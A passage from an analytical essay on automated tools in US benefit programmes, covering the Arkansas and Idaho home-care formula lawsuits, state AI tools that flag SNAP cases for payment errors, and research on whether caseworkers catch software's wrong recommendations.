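The second fault was that the vendor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. Hundreds of people were given the wrong number of hours, mostly too few, and the vendor's president called it "an error on our part". In emails that Lecher saw, state officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. One official eventually wrote that compensating people felt like the right thing to do.

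A nurse would have had trouble spotting either fault, because the assessment recorded the diagnosis correctly and nothing on the form showed that the software had ignored or misread it.

### *Ledgerwood* and the end of the formula

Jacobs's lawsuit won her a better explanation but left the formula in place. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her on the notices but for the state on her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards for setting hours. DHS then began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and resumed the cuts. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling and lost them again under the new notices. DHS quietly restored them while she was appealing.

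Bradley Ledgerwood and six other people sued in state court in January 2017. Ledgerwood was a city councillor with cerebral palsy, and his mother had left her job to become his paid carer. The plaintiffs argued that DHS had adopted the formula unlawfully because its public notice of the new rules had not mentioned the change in method. Danielle Citron had objected to Colorado's benefits software on similar grounds.

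The trial court temporarily barred DHS from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or cutting their hours under the formula. DHS appealed, arguing that it had substantially complied with the notice rules and that the plaintiffs should have used the ordinary appeals process first. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The plaintiffs said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A case summary by Midpage (2017) lists going without food and remaining in soiled clothing among the effects. The justices held that money could not repair such harm and that the plaintiffs would probably win their claim that DHS had not complied with the notice rules.

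They won in May 2018, when the trial court barred DHS from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. DHS could not simply return to the old method, because CMS had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. A CMS official told the state that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

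DHS asked the legislature for an emergency rule. The trial court held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that DHS appeared to have circumvented the trial court's order. DHS then adopted a new rule with a different method, and in April 2019 the supreme court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state courts never decided whether the formula gave people enough care.

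### What replaced it, and the second federal lawsuit

Since January 2019, a nurse from Optum, a private contractor, has carried out the assessment. An algorithm uses the answers to assign the person to a tier, which determines whether they qualify. If they do, a DHS nurse writes a service plan that sets the hours. Human judgment therefore plays a larger part in setting the hours than it did under the old formula, but eligibility depends on the software. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' side, reports that the new system classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible.

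Ginger Elder had been receiving about 30 hours a week when the new assessment found her ineligible. She appealed at once and asked to keep her care in the meantime, as federal law allows. DHS ended it anyway on 25 March 2019, and she had none for two months. The department later withdrew its decision and gave her about 30 hours again. Two other people whose hours DHS had cut, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor, also lost care while their appeals were pending, and the three sued together.

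In their complaint, they blamed a default in the software. According to the allegations recounted in *Elder v. Gillespie et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021), the system cut or ended benefits within ten days after DHS sent the notice unless staff stopped it. Several divisions had to enter information by hand to do so, which took at least three working days, and the appeals office often took three to 11 days just to pass on the request. A person could appeal on time and still lose their care because staff had not processed the appeal quickly enough.

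Officials at the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) claimed immunity from paying damages, the defence that later succeeded for Michigan officials in the MiDAS litigation. In December 2022 a federal appeals court unanimously let the Arkansas case go ahead. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal fees, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). The state also agreed to change its appeal procedures and notices, train staff, and give people longer to appeal without losing care. DHS had separately proposed a rule to reverse the default, so that benefits would continue during an appeal unless the person opted out.

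### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho used a formula to set a yearly budget for each adult in its Medicaid programme for people with developmental disabilities. In 2011 and 2012 many of these budgets fell sharply. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023) describes one man whose budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, even though the state's own assessor noted that losing services would make him less independent and cause him to lose skills. Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected, asked the state how it had calculated the budgets, and its lawyers called the method a "trade secret". He sued in January 2012, and within weeks a court ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

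#### A prediction of spending

An assessor hired by a state contractor interviewed the person and usually a relative or guardian, then filled in a form of about six pages. The spreadsheet converted each answer into dollars:

budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

In one plaintiff's case, the constant was $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments. These figures come from Judge B. Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho.

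This is the form of a linear regression, a statistical method that chooses the constant and the amounts to bring the totals as close as possible to known results. Idaho's analyst used past assessments and spending to predict what each person would spend. Such a model estimates the average for people with similar answers. If two people give the same answers but one needs $40,000 of care and the other $60,000, the model may give both $50,000, which is accurate on average but leaves the second person $10,000 short. The model also predicts spending, which is lower than need for anyone who previously went without necessary care.

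The state started with records from 2009 and 2010 and had to discard most of them.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Records at the start | 3,512 |
| Discarded as plainly erroneous | About 1,300 |
| Discarded because the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems | 643 |
| Loaded into the statistical software after further exclusions | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One of the excluded records listed a person's budget as $24 million. Winmill wrote that the state had left out 66% of the original sample, but it kept only 733 of the 3,512 records, so it left out about 79%.

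Idaho argued that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant. That would be a good answer if the missing records were a random selection, but the state's analyst found that one region was underrepresented, probably because it had changed how it kept its database. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

#### What the court decided

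Idaho's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, or roughly 360 to 540 of about 3,600 participants. The state replied that the average person spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill pointed out that both could be true. The state knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many budgets were too small.

In March 2016 the judge held that Idaho's tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process. He ordered the state to produce a plan for improving the tool and testing it regularly. He did not require perfection or tell Idaho to ignore costs, and he rejected a claim that budget limits by themselves discriminated against people with developmental disabilities.

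Winmill had already rejected two versions of the budget notice for failing to explain why a budget had fallen, and the federal appeals court had agreed about the first. He now rejected a third version, which let an assessor tick a box saying they had "observed or verified" a change. If the information had come from someone else, the recipient would not learn what the assessor had relied on.

The state agreed to develop a new tool, and the court approved the settlement in January 2017, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). Idaho planned to introduce the replacement in June 2022, but the plaintiffs' lawyers objected. Early data suggested that the new budgets would meet the needs of 23% of one group of users "not at all" and those of another 23% only "somewhat". The publisher of the new assessment also wanted to withhold its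 manual from the people being assessed, but the court refused to allow this. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders. As of November 2025, Idaho still had no fair replacement, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

### A Michigan budget method

A state or county can also reduce care without changing the hours in a person's plan. In 2015 Washtenaw County, Michigan, changed how it calculated budgets for disabled people who hired their own helpers. It had paid an hourly rate and covered costs such as transport separately, but now a single hourly rate had to cover everything. Recipients said they could no longer afford to hire helpers for all the hours in their plans.

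A federal judge dismissed their lawsuit, but the Sixth Circuit revived it in *Waskul v. Washtenaw County Community Mental Health* (2020). The court held that they had plausible claims under the Medicaid Act and disability discrimination law. It did not decide whether the budgets were too low.

### The case for formulas

Arkansas argued that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that a formula would be more objective. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of bias. Still, dozens of nurses with wide discretion probably did not always give similar people similar hours, and they may have given too few to some of the 43% of people whose hours went up under the formula. Fries also argued that a formula backed by research helps a state share out a limited budget.

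A formula gives consistent results only if assessors score people consistently. If it has sharp cut-offs, a small disagreement between assessors can make a large difference in care. De Liban said he had seen the same people get very different scores when their condition had not changed, whereas Fries said studies suggest this rarely happens. According to Eppink, Idaho had not checked whether its assessors scored people alike. Winmill found that a few points could change a budget there by thousands of dollars.

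A formula can also be consistent and still provide too little care. Suppose two neighbours have the same needs, but under the old system one nurse gave one of them 50 hours and another nurse gave the other 40. A formula that gives both of them 32 hours removes the unfairness between them but may leave both without help at bedtime. Research can support ranking one group above another, but someone still has to choose the number of hours for each group. Vincent Mor, a health-policy professor at Brown University and a member of interRAI, told Lecher that this choice is as much political as administrative.

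Osman and colleagues argue that no automated tool for home care decisions is a good one. They note that a person who qualifies for home care in one state might not qualify in many others, and conclude that the tools cannot be objective measures of need. The variation shows that the scores contain policy choices, but it does not establish that nurses would do better, because a state with a fixed budget would have to limit nurses' decisions too.

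The courts still allowed states to use formulas. Marshall dismissed the claim about standards, the state courts objected to how Arkansas had adopted its rule, and Winmill told Idaho to fix its tool.

### Whether an exception process returns the decision to a person

Fries says he advises states to phase in his formulas and let people adjust the results to some extent, and that Arkansas did not listen. Idaho once let staff reconsider the budgets that the tool produced, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. This suggests that staff who could assess a person's needs and change the budget often disagreed with the formula, although, as with appeals in Michigan and Tennessee, the figure is not an error rate for the whole programme.

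Idaho abolished that process. People could still appeal, and one of two programme managers would read the file, sometimes at length. But under a 2011 state law, the manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the law nor the agency defined the phrase, so the managers used their own judgement. They gave no reasons when they refused. A hearing officer could send a case back to the agency but could not change the budget. According to Eppink, hearing officers would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result".

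Appealing was also difficult. About 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with appeals. People could look at the scoring booklet used in their assessment but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright. Winmill ordered the state to let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet, to define "health and safety" in writing, and to make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help them before it confirmed a cut.

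With those changes, a manager would come much closer to deciding the cases of people who appealed. For everyone else, the formula's figure would stand unless somebody challenged it. An exception process gives a reviewer control of a case only if the case reaches the reviewer, who must also be allowed to set a different amount based on need.

In Arkansas, only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, mostly on procedural grounds. The cerebral palsy error came to light only through the litigation, not through those appeals.

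## AI tools that flag cases for caseworkers

Several states have recently bought AI tools that look for food aid (SNAP) cases that may contain a payment error and send them to a caseworker to review. The caseworker is free to decide, unlike the nurse in Arkansas, who could not change the hours that the state's home-care formula set. States want these tools because, from October 2027, a state's payment error rate will determine how much of its SNAP benefits it has to pay for.

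In November 2026, Rebecca Plevin investigated these purchases for the news site Proof News in *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*. The public-radio programme Marketplace called the systems "untested" in its coverage of the investigation. Advocates had warned in June 2026 that there was little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

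### What the tools do

In *Accuracy Assistant helps states improve the accuracy of benefit issuance*, the contractor Maximus describes a product it sells that combines the usual functions of these tools. Software extracts details from the documents in a case, such as the pay on a payslip, and points out inconsistencies with other information in the case. A statistical model based on past errors also gives each case a risk profile. Staff look into the high-risk cases before the state issues benefits, while low-risk cases go ahead.

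A caseworker can check a flagged inconsistency by opening the payslip, but a risk score is harder to check because it does not point to anything specific in the file. If the vendor trains the model only on payment errors, the training data also leaves out wrongful denials, since people who were denied benefits received no payment.

The timing of the flag affects what the household can lose. Michigan's tool reviews cases before approval, so a flag can delay or block an application. Nevada's tool scores people who already receive benefits, so a flag can lead to reduced or terminated benefits.

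### Michigan's MiCARA

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with fixed rules to check SNAP cases for errors before staff approve them, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek article that draws on the Proof News investigation. It runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building machine-learning and generative AI systems. Erin Stover, a spokesperson for the state's health department, said that the department does not use "public-facing generative AI" to process cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Her statement would not rule out a language model inside the state's own secure system.

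David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state senate subcommittee in March 2026 that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. With the AI tool, the department had done 17,500 reviews in three months. Blake reports that these reviews identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, but Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* quotes Knezek attributing that sum to about 1,500 case reads, an average of $100 per read. Officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that is correct.

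Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud". His department's guide, the State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)*, describes most payment errors as unintentional. If caseworkers take a flag as a sign of fraud, they are more likely to demand further proof from the applicant, when they might otherwise have rechecked the arithmetic for a mistake.

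### Nevada, West Virginia and Florida

Nevada approved a $2.1 million contract in January 2026 for two services, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year*. Software from the analytics company SAS flags anomalies in people's cases, and a service from Equifax tracks their income between renewals. The services started in March and April.

The SAS software analyses every active SNAP case. Each month it scores the state's benefit decisions by how likely they are to be wrong and how much money is at stake. In the first two months, caseworkers who investigated the results found $130,000 in monthly overpayments, according to SAS. Nevadans receive roughly $1 billion a year in SNAP benefits, or $83 million a month, so correcting those overpayments would lower the payment error rate by about 0.15 percentage points. Kelly Cantrelle, who oversees SNAP in Nevada,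 had hoped that the two services together would lower it by up to two percentage points. The services may detect more errors the longer they run.

The software's effect will be hard to separate from that of Nevada's other changes. In June 2025 the state began requiring documents for rent and other housing costs, interviewing people at every application and renewal, and having supervisors review cases before approval instead of after. Cantrelle said in The Nevada Independent's *Despite low error rate, Nevada may still need to pay millions* that the agency had knowingly taken people's word on housing costs to pay them sooner.

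West Virginia spent $876,000 on SAS's software and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027, so it can't have had much effect on the state's error rate for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. An audit by the accounting firm BDO (2026) found that the state's eligibility process was "predominantly manual", so staff will have to follow up on the software's scores largely by hand.

Florida's plans are less clear. The legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor that could use machine learning for "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations", in budget language quoted by Rep. Frost's office (2026). Garcia pointed out in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families* that the text left unclear whether the software would change determinations itself or flag them for staff to change. In August, seven members of Congress asked the state how the vendor would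 ensure human oversight and how recipients could appeal.

Florida's agency signed a deal with Executive Information Solutions on 11 September, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). The state's preliminary error rate for fiscal 2026 rose from 14.49% to 14.61%, which the article suggests is a sign that the legislature's effort has backfired. The software cannot have caused the rise, because those figures cover cases only up to May, months before the state had a vendor.

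### What states stand to pay

The tools are cheap compared with the bills that states hope to avoid. The July 2025 law sets each state's share of benefit costs in steps:

| Payment error rate | State's share of SNAP benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The percentage applies to all the benefits a state issues, including those it pays correctly, so a small change near a threshold can greatly change what the state owes. Nevada, for example, would owe about $44 million a year at 6.22% and nothing at 5.99%.

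| State | Spending on the AI tool | Payment error rate, fiscal 2025 | Estimated yearly bill at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Not separately reported | 9.89% | $300 million |
| Nevada | About $1 million | 6.22% | $44 million |
| West Virginia | $876,000 | 6.69% | $27 million |
| Florida | $4 million | 12.97% | $1 billion |

Michigan is spending $37.5 million to lower its SNAP payment error rate, including $12 million on IT, $10 million on staff and overtime, and $6 million on the consulting firm McKinsey, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*.

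For the first year, states can use their 2025 or 2026 SNAP error rate, whichever is better for them. USDA will not publish the 2026 rates until June 2027. Florida's 2025 rate was high enough for the top charge but below the 13.33% at which the law delays payment. If its final 2026 rate is at least 13.33%, Florida will not have to pay until fiscal 2030, according to WLRN's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)* (2026). A higher error rate could therefore save the state money, at least for a while.

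Supporters of the law argue that states were careless with federal money because they did not have to pay for their errors. A USDA spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that the law holds states accountable for "years of program mismanagement". A financial penalty gives agencies a reason to fix bad data entry and train staff, which would help claimants too. Cantrelle said people caused nine in ten of Nevada's errors, mostly through simple mistakes. But a state can also improve its error rate without correcting anything, because the rate does not count people the state wrongly refuses.

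### How refusing eligible people lowers the error rate

Suppose a state pays 100,000 eligible households an average of $300 a month. For 80,000 of them, the amount is easy to work out, and staff get 4% of the dollars wrong. The other 20,000 have irregular work hours or complicated living arrangements, and staff get 15% of the dollars wrong. The state then denies benefits to 3,000 of those 20,000 households because it doubts their paperwork.

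| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 100,000 | 97,000 |
| Benefits per month | $30 million | $29.1 million |
| Paid in the wrong amount | $1.86 million | $1.725 million |
| Payment error rate | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| State's yearly share of benefits | $18 million | $0 |

The state saves $18 million a year, and the 3,000 households lose $10.8 million in food aid. The remaining households get the same amounts as before, whether or not those amounts were correct. The state could have reached a 5.9% error rate without refusing anyone if staff had reduced errors in the complicated cases from 15% to 13.5%. AI flags could help with that, but staff would need time to work out the correct amounts.

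Seth DiStefano of the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy fears that states are already denying complicated cases, such as grandparents raising grandchildren. "Just denying them outright does not count to your error rate, right?" he told Kersey (2026), in *14K West Virginians have lost food assistance because of Big Beautiful Bill*. He did not have figures to show that this was happening.

States have been accused of manipulating this measure before, when the federal government paid bonuses for low error rates and far less money was at stake. According to the Justice Department, Florida's agency paid $17.5 million to settle allegations that it began biasing its quality-control reviews in 2010 to lower its error rate. The allegations concerned false reporting rather than refusals of benefits, and the settlement does not prove them.

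### How a flag can become a denial

A flag can lead to a denial even if the caseworker never decides to reject the applicant. Suppose a waiter applies for SNAP and reports average earnings of $1,600 a month. His shifts vary, and the software flags his application because his latest payslip suggests he earns $2,100 a month. His caseworker could average several payslips or phone the restaurant, but instead asks him for two months of payslips and a letter from his manager within ten days. If he misses the deadline, his application can be denied.

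The applicant sends the payslips, but his manager never writes the letter. On day 30 the income field is still marked unverified, and the eligibility system closes the application. If the software had not flagged him, the caseworker might have accepted his first payslips and approved the application.

The software flagged a difference, the caseworker asked the waiter for proof, and the deadline was the same for everyone. No one decided that he earned too much. The state would record a procedural denial, and his notice would probably not mention the flag.

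The caseworker could have prevented this, but approving the claim on incomplete evidence would have risked a payment error.

Neither the agencies' accounts nor the news coverage of the four states identifies anyone who wrongly lost or was refused food aid because of one of these AI flags. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the tools are new and people in the waiter's position would have no way of knowing that software had flagged them.

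Helen Comer, a West Virginian who had left her job to care for her parents, was receiving $24 a month in SNAP when the state picked her case for an ordinary quality review in April 2026. She told Kersey that gathering her bank statements and retirement records was not worth it for that amount, and her benefits stopped. Nothing suggests that AI selected her, and the review might have found her ineligible. But her case shows how a request for proof can end a benefit before anyone has established whether the person qualifies. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services likewise warns people it randomly selects for quality review that it may close their case if they do not respond.

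### What would test the officials' claim

Stover told Proof News that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." Officials in Nevada and West Virginia also say that their tools assist caseworkers rather than replace them. These statements could all be true of the waiter's case, since a caseworker was responsible for it throughout. The states have not published the records an outsider would need to find out how much the flags influence decisions.

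In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan filed a public-records request for audit logs, accuracy data, staff training materials and the procedures for reviewing flags from the AI tool the state uses to assess SNAP applications (*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and whether the state had sought federal approval. Several of these records would show whether a caseworker can dismiss a flag without asking for more documents.

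The ACLU also asked how many applications had gone through the tool and what share had ended in approval, denial or a recalculated benefit. Those figures alone would not show whether the flags cause denials. If 20% of the applications that went through MiCARA were denied, the denial rate might have been the same without the tool. Comparing flagged with unflagged cases would not show whether flags cause denials either, because flagged cases are probably more complicated to begin with.

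A fairer test would let the software score every case but hide a random selection of its flags from caseworkers. Suppose caseworkers receive 1,000 flagged applications with the flag visible and another 1,000 with it hidden. If 120 of the first group and 70 of the second end in procedural denials, the flags probably caused about 50 of the denials in the first group. Reviewers could then contact the people refused and check how many had qualified. The state would miss some payment errors in the cases with hidden flags, which matters when its payment error rate is close to a threshold.

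The evidence would support the officials' account if both groups lost benefits at about the same rate and caseworkers often dismissed flags after looking at the evidence in the case. The account would be much less plausible if caseworkers almost never dismissed a flag, or if seeing flags led them to deny many more eligible people.

Nevada has said that its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays, according to Blake. Confirming that would require rechecking the flagged cases that later closed. States already have staff who do similar work. West Virginia's quality-control division, for example, reviews a sample of denials and terminations, called "negative" cases, and the West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *Federal Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* gives the causes of the errors the division found. Once the SAS software is running, the division could also record whether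 the software had flagged each case.

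## Whether human review catches wrong denials

State officials defend AI tools by saying that a caseworker makes every decision. How much this protects claimants depends on how often caseworkers notice the software's mistakes. How often agencies wrongly deny benefits without the software also matters, because a tool that makes many mistakes may still do better than unaided staff.

### How often agencies get refusals wrong

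SNAP's case and procedural error rate gives a rough baseline. It comes from a separate sample of denials that states must review under federal regulations (*7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C*, 2023). The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reported a national rate of 43.81% for fiscal 2024, with state rates ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. These were the latest national figures as of June 2026.

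The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) describes a review of 811 denials. Reviewers looked at the last action on each case and checked both the decision and the notice. They found errors in 139 cases, or 17%, against a state goal of 1%.

Of the 139 errors, 31 concerned notices, and half of those were letters sent to the wrong address. Another 25 concerned the handling of applications, mostly its timing. The other 83, about 10% of the refusals reviewed, involved other mistakes, such as a wrong income calculation or a wrong finding that someone had moved away. In four cases, the state had refused people for missing documents that had arrived or were already in the file. In at least 16, staff had not followed up on inconsistent or incomplete information. A second person reading the file carefully could have caught many of these errors.

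New Mexico's 17% is the state's own figure, and federal officials adjust such figures after re-examining some of the cases. The official rate for the previous year was 53.56%. Either the state improved a great deal in a year, or federal reviewers find many errors that state reviewers miss.

Missouri's rate for fiscal 2024 was only 22.22%, the sixth lowest of 53 states and territories, in the same year that a federal judge ruled against its interview system. Missed interviews probably explain the low rate. According to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026), a denial for a missed interview counts as proper even if the applicant could not get through to a caseworker.

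However, FRAC misreads a rate above 50% as meaning that a state has wrongly refused more than half of its eligible applicants and recipients. The rate measures errors as a share of refusals. Suppose a state pays 9,500 eligible households, wrongly refuses another 500, and correctly refuses 500 that do not qualify. Its error rate is 50%, but it has refused only 5% of eligible households.

Staff made some of these denials, eligibility systems issued others, and many involved both, so the figures don't cleanly measure how people perform without software. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that wrong denials were rare before AI tools arrived. The figures also show that reviewers can find many errors when they have the file and are assigned to look for them.

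### Whether officials defer to software

Unlike auditors, caseworkers reviewing a proposed denial start with an answer. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how such answers affect public decisions in three experiments in the Netherlands.

To test whether people are especially prone to following computer output, the studies gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's in the first study, of 605 people, or the second, of 904. The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, also found no such difference.

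The second study did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more careful because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities policed childcare benefits using an algorithm with discriminatory results.

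The experiments show that participants did not trust advice from an algorithm more than advice from an expert. They may still have trusted both too much, so the findings don't establish that human reviewers catch wrong denials. A caseworker who approves a wrong denial because it looks official does the same harm whether software or a colleague drafted it. The participants also judged invented teachers and had no queue of other cases waiting, so the results may not apply to caseworkers.

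Dutch police officers similarly followed a mock crime-prediction system's recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, according to the experiment in *‘Just like I thought’*. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the officers trusted them. The officers did not defer blindly, so they could presumably reject some bad advice. But a reviewer who relies on intuition will mostly catch errors that look surprising. For example, a reviewer who already suspects that waiters hide their tips will see nothing odd in a flag on a waiter's income.

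### Caseworkers who received wrong advice about food aid

The test closest to benefit work is a randomised experiment by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLMs in social services*. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers with an average of about four years' experience from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims.

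Each of the 125 participants answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the topics on mistakes that state agencies make, and two experts checked every answer. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw suggestions from a chatbot. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

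The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers without them got 49% of the questions right, and those with them averaged 70%.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The researchers examined the effect of wrong suggestions using 35 questions for which some participants had received one. These questions were harder than average.

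| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% right | 73% right | 18.5% right |
| The hard ones | 22% right | 68% right | 13% right |

A wrong suggestion therefore halved the share of correct answers. With four or five options per question, 18.5% correct is slightly worse than guessing. The drop was largest on the easy questions, where 75% of answers were right without help and a wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers evidently got easy questions wrong that they would have got right without the suggestion.

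They also had little idea how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimates of it was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, which did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, and experience made little difference.

Because caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad, they also rejected correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. When the chatbot was very accurate, the caseworkers' changes made its answers worse on average.

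It is unclear how far these findings apply to a state office. State eligibility workers know SNAP better than non-profit staff, who cover a dozen or more programmes. State workers can also check the case file or the manual, whereas the researchers asked participants not to use other tools. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, though the results were similar when they were excluded. On the other hand, participants spent less than 40 seconds on a typical question, and a caseworker with a long queue may not have much longer.

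The company Nava built the real chatbot on which the experiment was based, and later tried it in Los Angeles for 14 weeks. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* puts the gain in accuracy at 40%, which is probably the same improvement expressed as a proportion of the 49% baseline. Use of the chatbot tended to decline over time. The trial concerned advice to people who help claimants, so it does not show how a state worker would treat a drafted denial.

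### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require some form of it. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they fail to spot bad advice and, when they override an algorithm, often do so for bad reasons.

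He also argues that requiring human review can lead a state to buy software that makes too many mistakes to run by itself, because having a caseworker review each result appears to solve the problem. If the caseworker catches few of the mistakes, claimants are worse off than if the state had rejected the software. The requirement also makes it easier to blame the caseworker for a failure that the vendor and senior officials could have prevented.

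Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence. Green argues that governments should stop assuming human review works, but he does not claim that it never can.

States' own records give some support to the view that review works when an agency designs it properly and measures the results. When Idaho let staff reconsider the home-care budgets set by its formula, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. After reviewers in Michigan stopped accepting averaged wages or an unanswered form as proof, they reversed 85% of the computer's fraud findings and 44% of those referred to an investigator.

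It is less clear which designs would help caseworkers who read software output every day. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word so that the caseworker can check it, but they had not yet tested this. They note that warnings about a tool's limits have shown little effect elsewhere and may make people distrust good advice too. Measuring how often reviewers catch errors would do more to settle the argument than any of these designs. An agency could slip cases with known wrong results into the ordinary queue and count how many its reviewers sent back. If they missed most of them, Green's objection would apply to that agency, however carefully it had written its oversight policy.

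### Nevada's drafted appeal rulings

Nevada's employment department has bought a tool from Google that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, which is a hard test of human review. The department started working with Google in September 2023 because it had a large backlog and few referees to hear cases, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

A referee employed by the state holds a video hearing on an unemployment claim, and software transcribes it. Google's AI tool compares the transcript and documents with similar cases and with state and federal law, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. A referee then checks the findings and legal references and must approve the ruling before it goes out.

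The department had wanted to use the tool since summer 2024, but it was not accurate enough. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or did not use all the documents. By March 2026 the department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults were fixed, and the launch was due within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A later opinion column describes the tool as already in use.

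This coverage reports no measured accuracy, only a contract requirement that state workers judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten. The state hopes for somewhat better. The requirement applies to all rulings combined, so a tool could meet it and still be wrong in far more than one in ten of its proposed denials. Workers will also probably agree with the tool too often if they read its draft before deciding for themselves.

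The pressure on referees comes from the time savings. Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person needs between ten minutes and several hours. Reviewing the tool's ruling then takes ten to 30 minutes. A referee therefore saves no time on a simple appeal that took ten minutes by hand, but at least two and a half hours on one that took three. Nearly all of the savings come from complicated appeals, which have the most to check. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* concluded that the state will save time only if the review is "very cursory".

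Human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll goes further in the Nevada Independent opinion column *Wrong answers, faster*. He expects review to become a formality because a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will be seen as a bottleneck. This account of the incentives is plausible and resembles Green's worry. But Driscoll also writes that reviewers systematically defer to machines even when they have contrary evidence in front of them, which is more than the Dutch experiments found.

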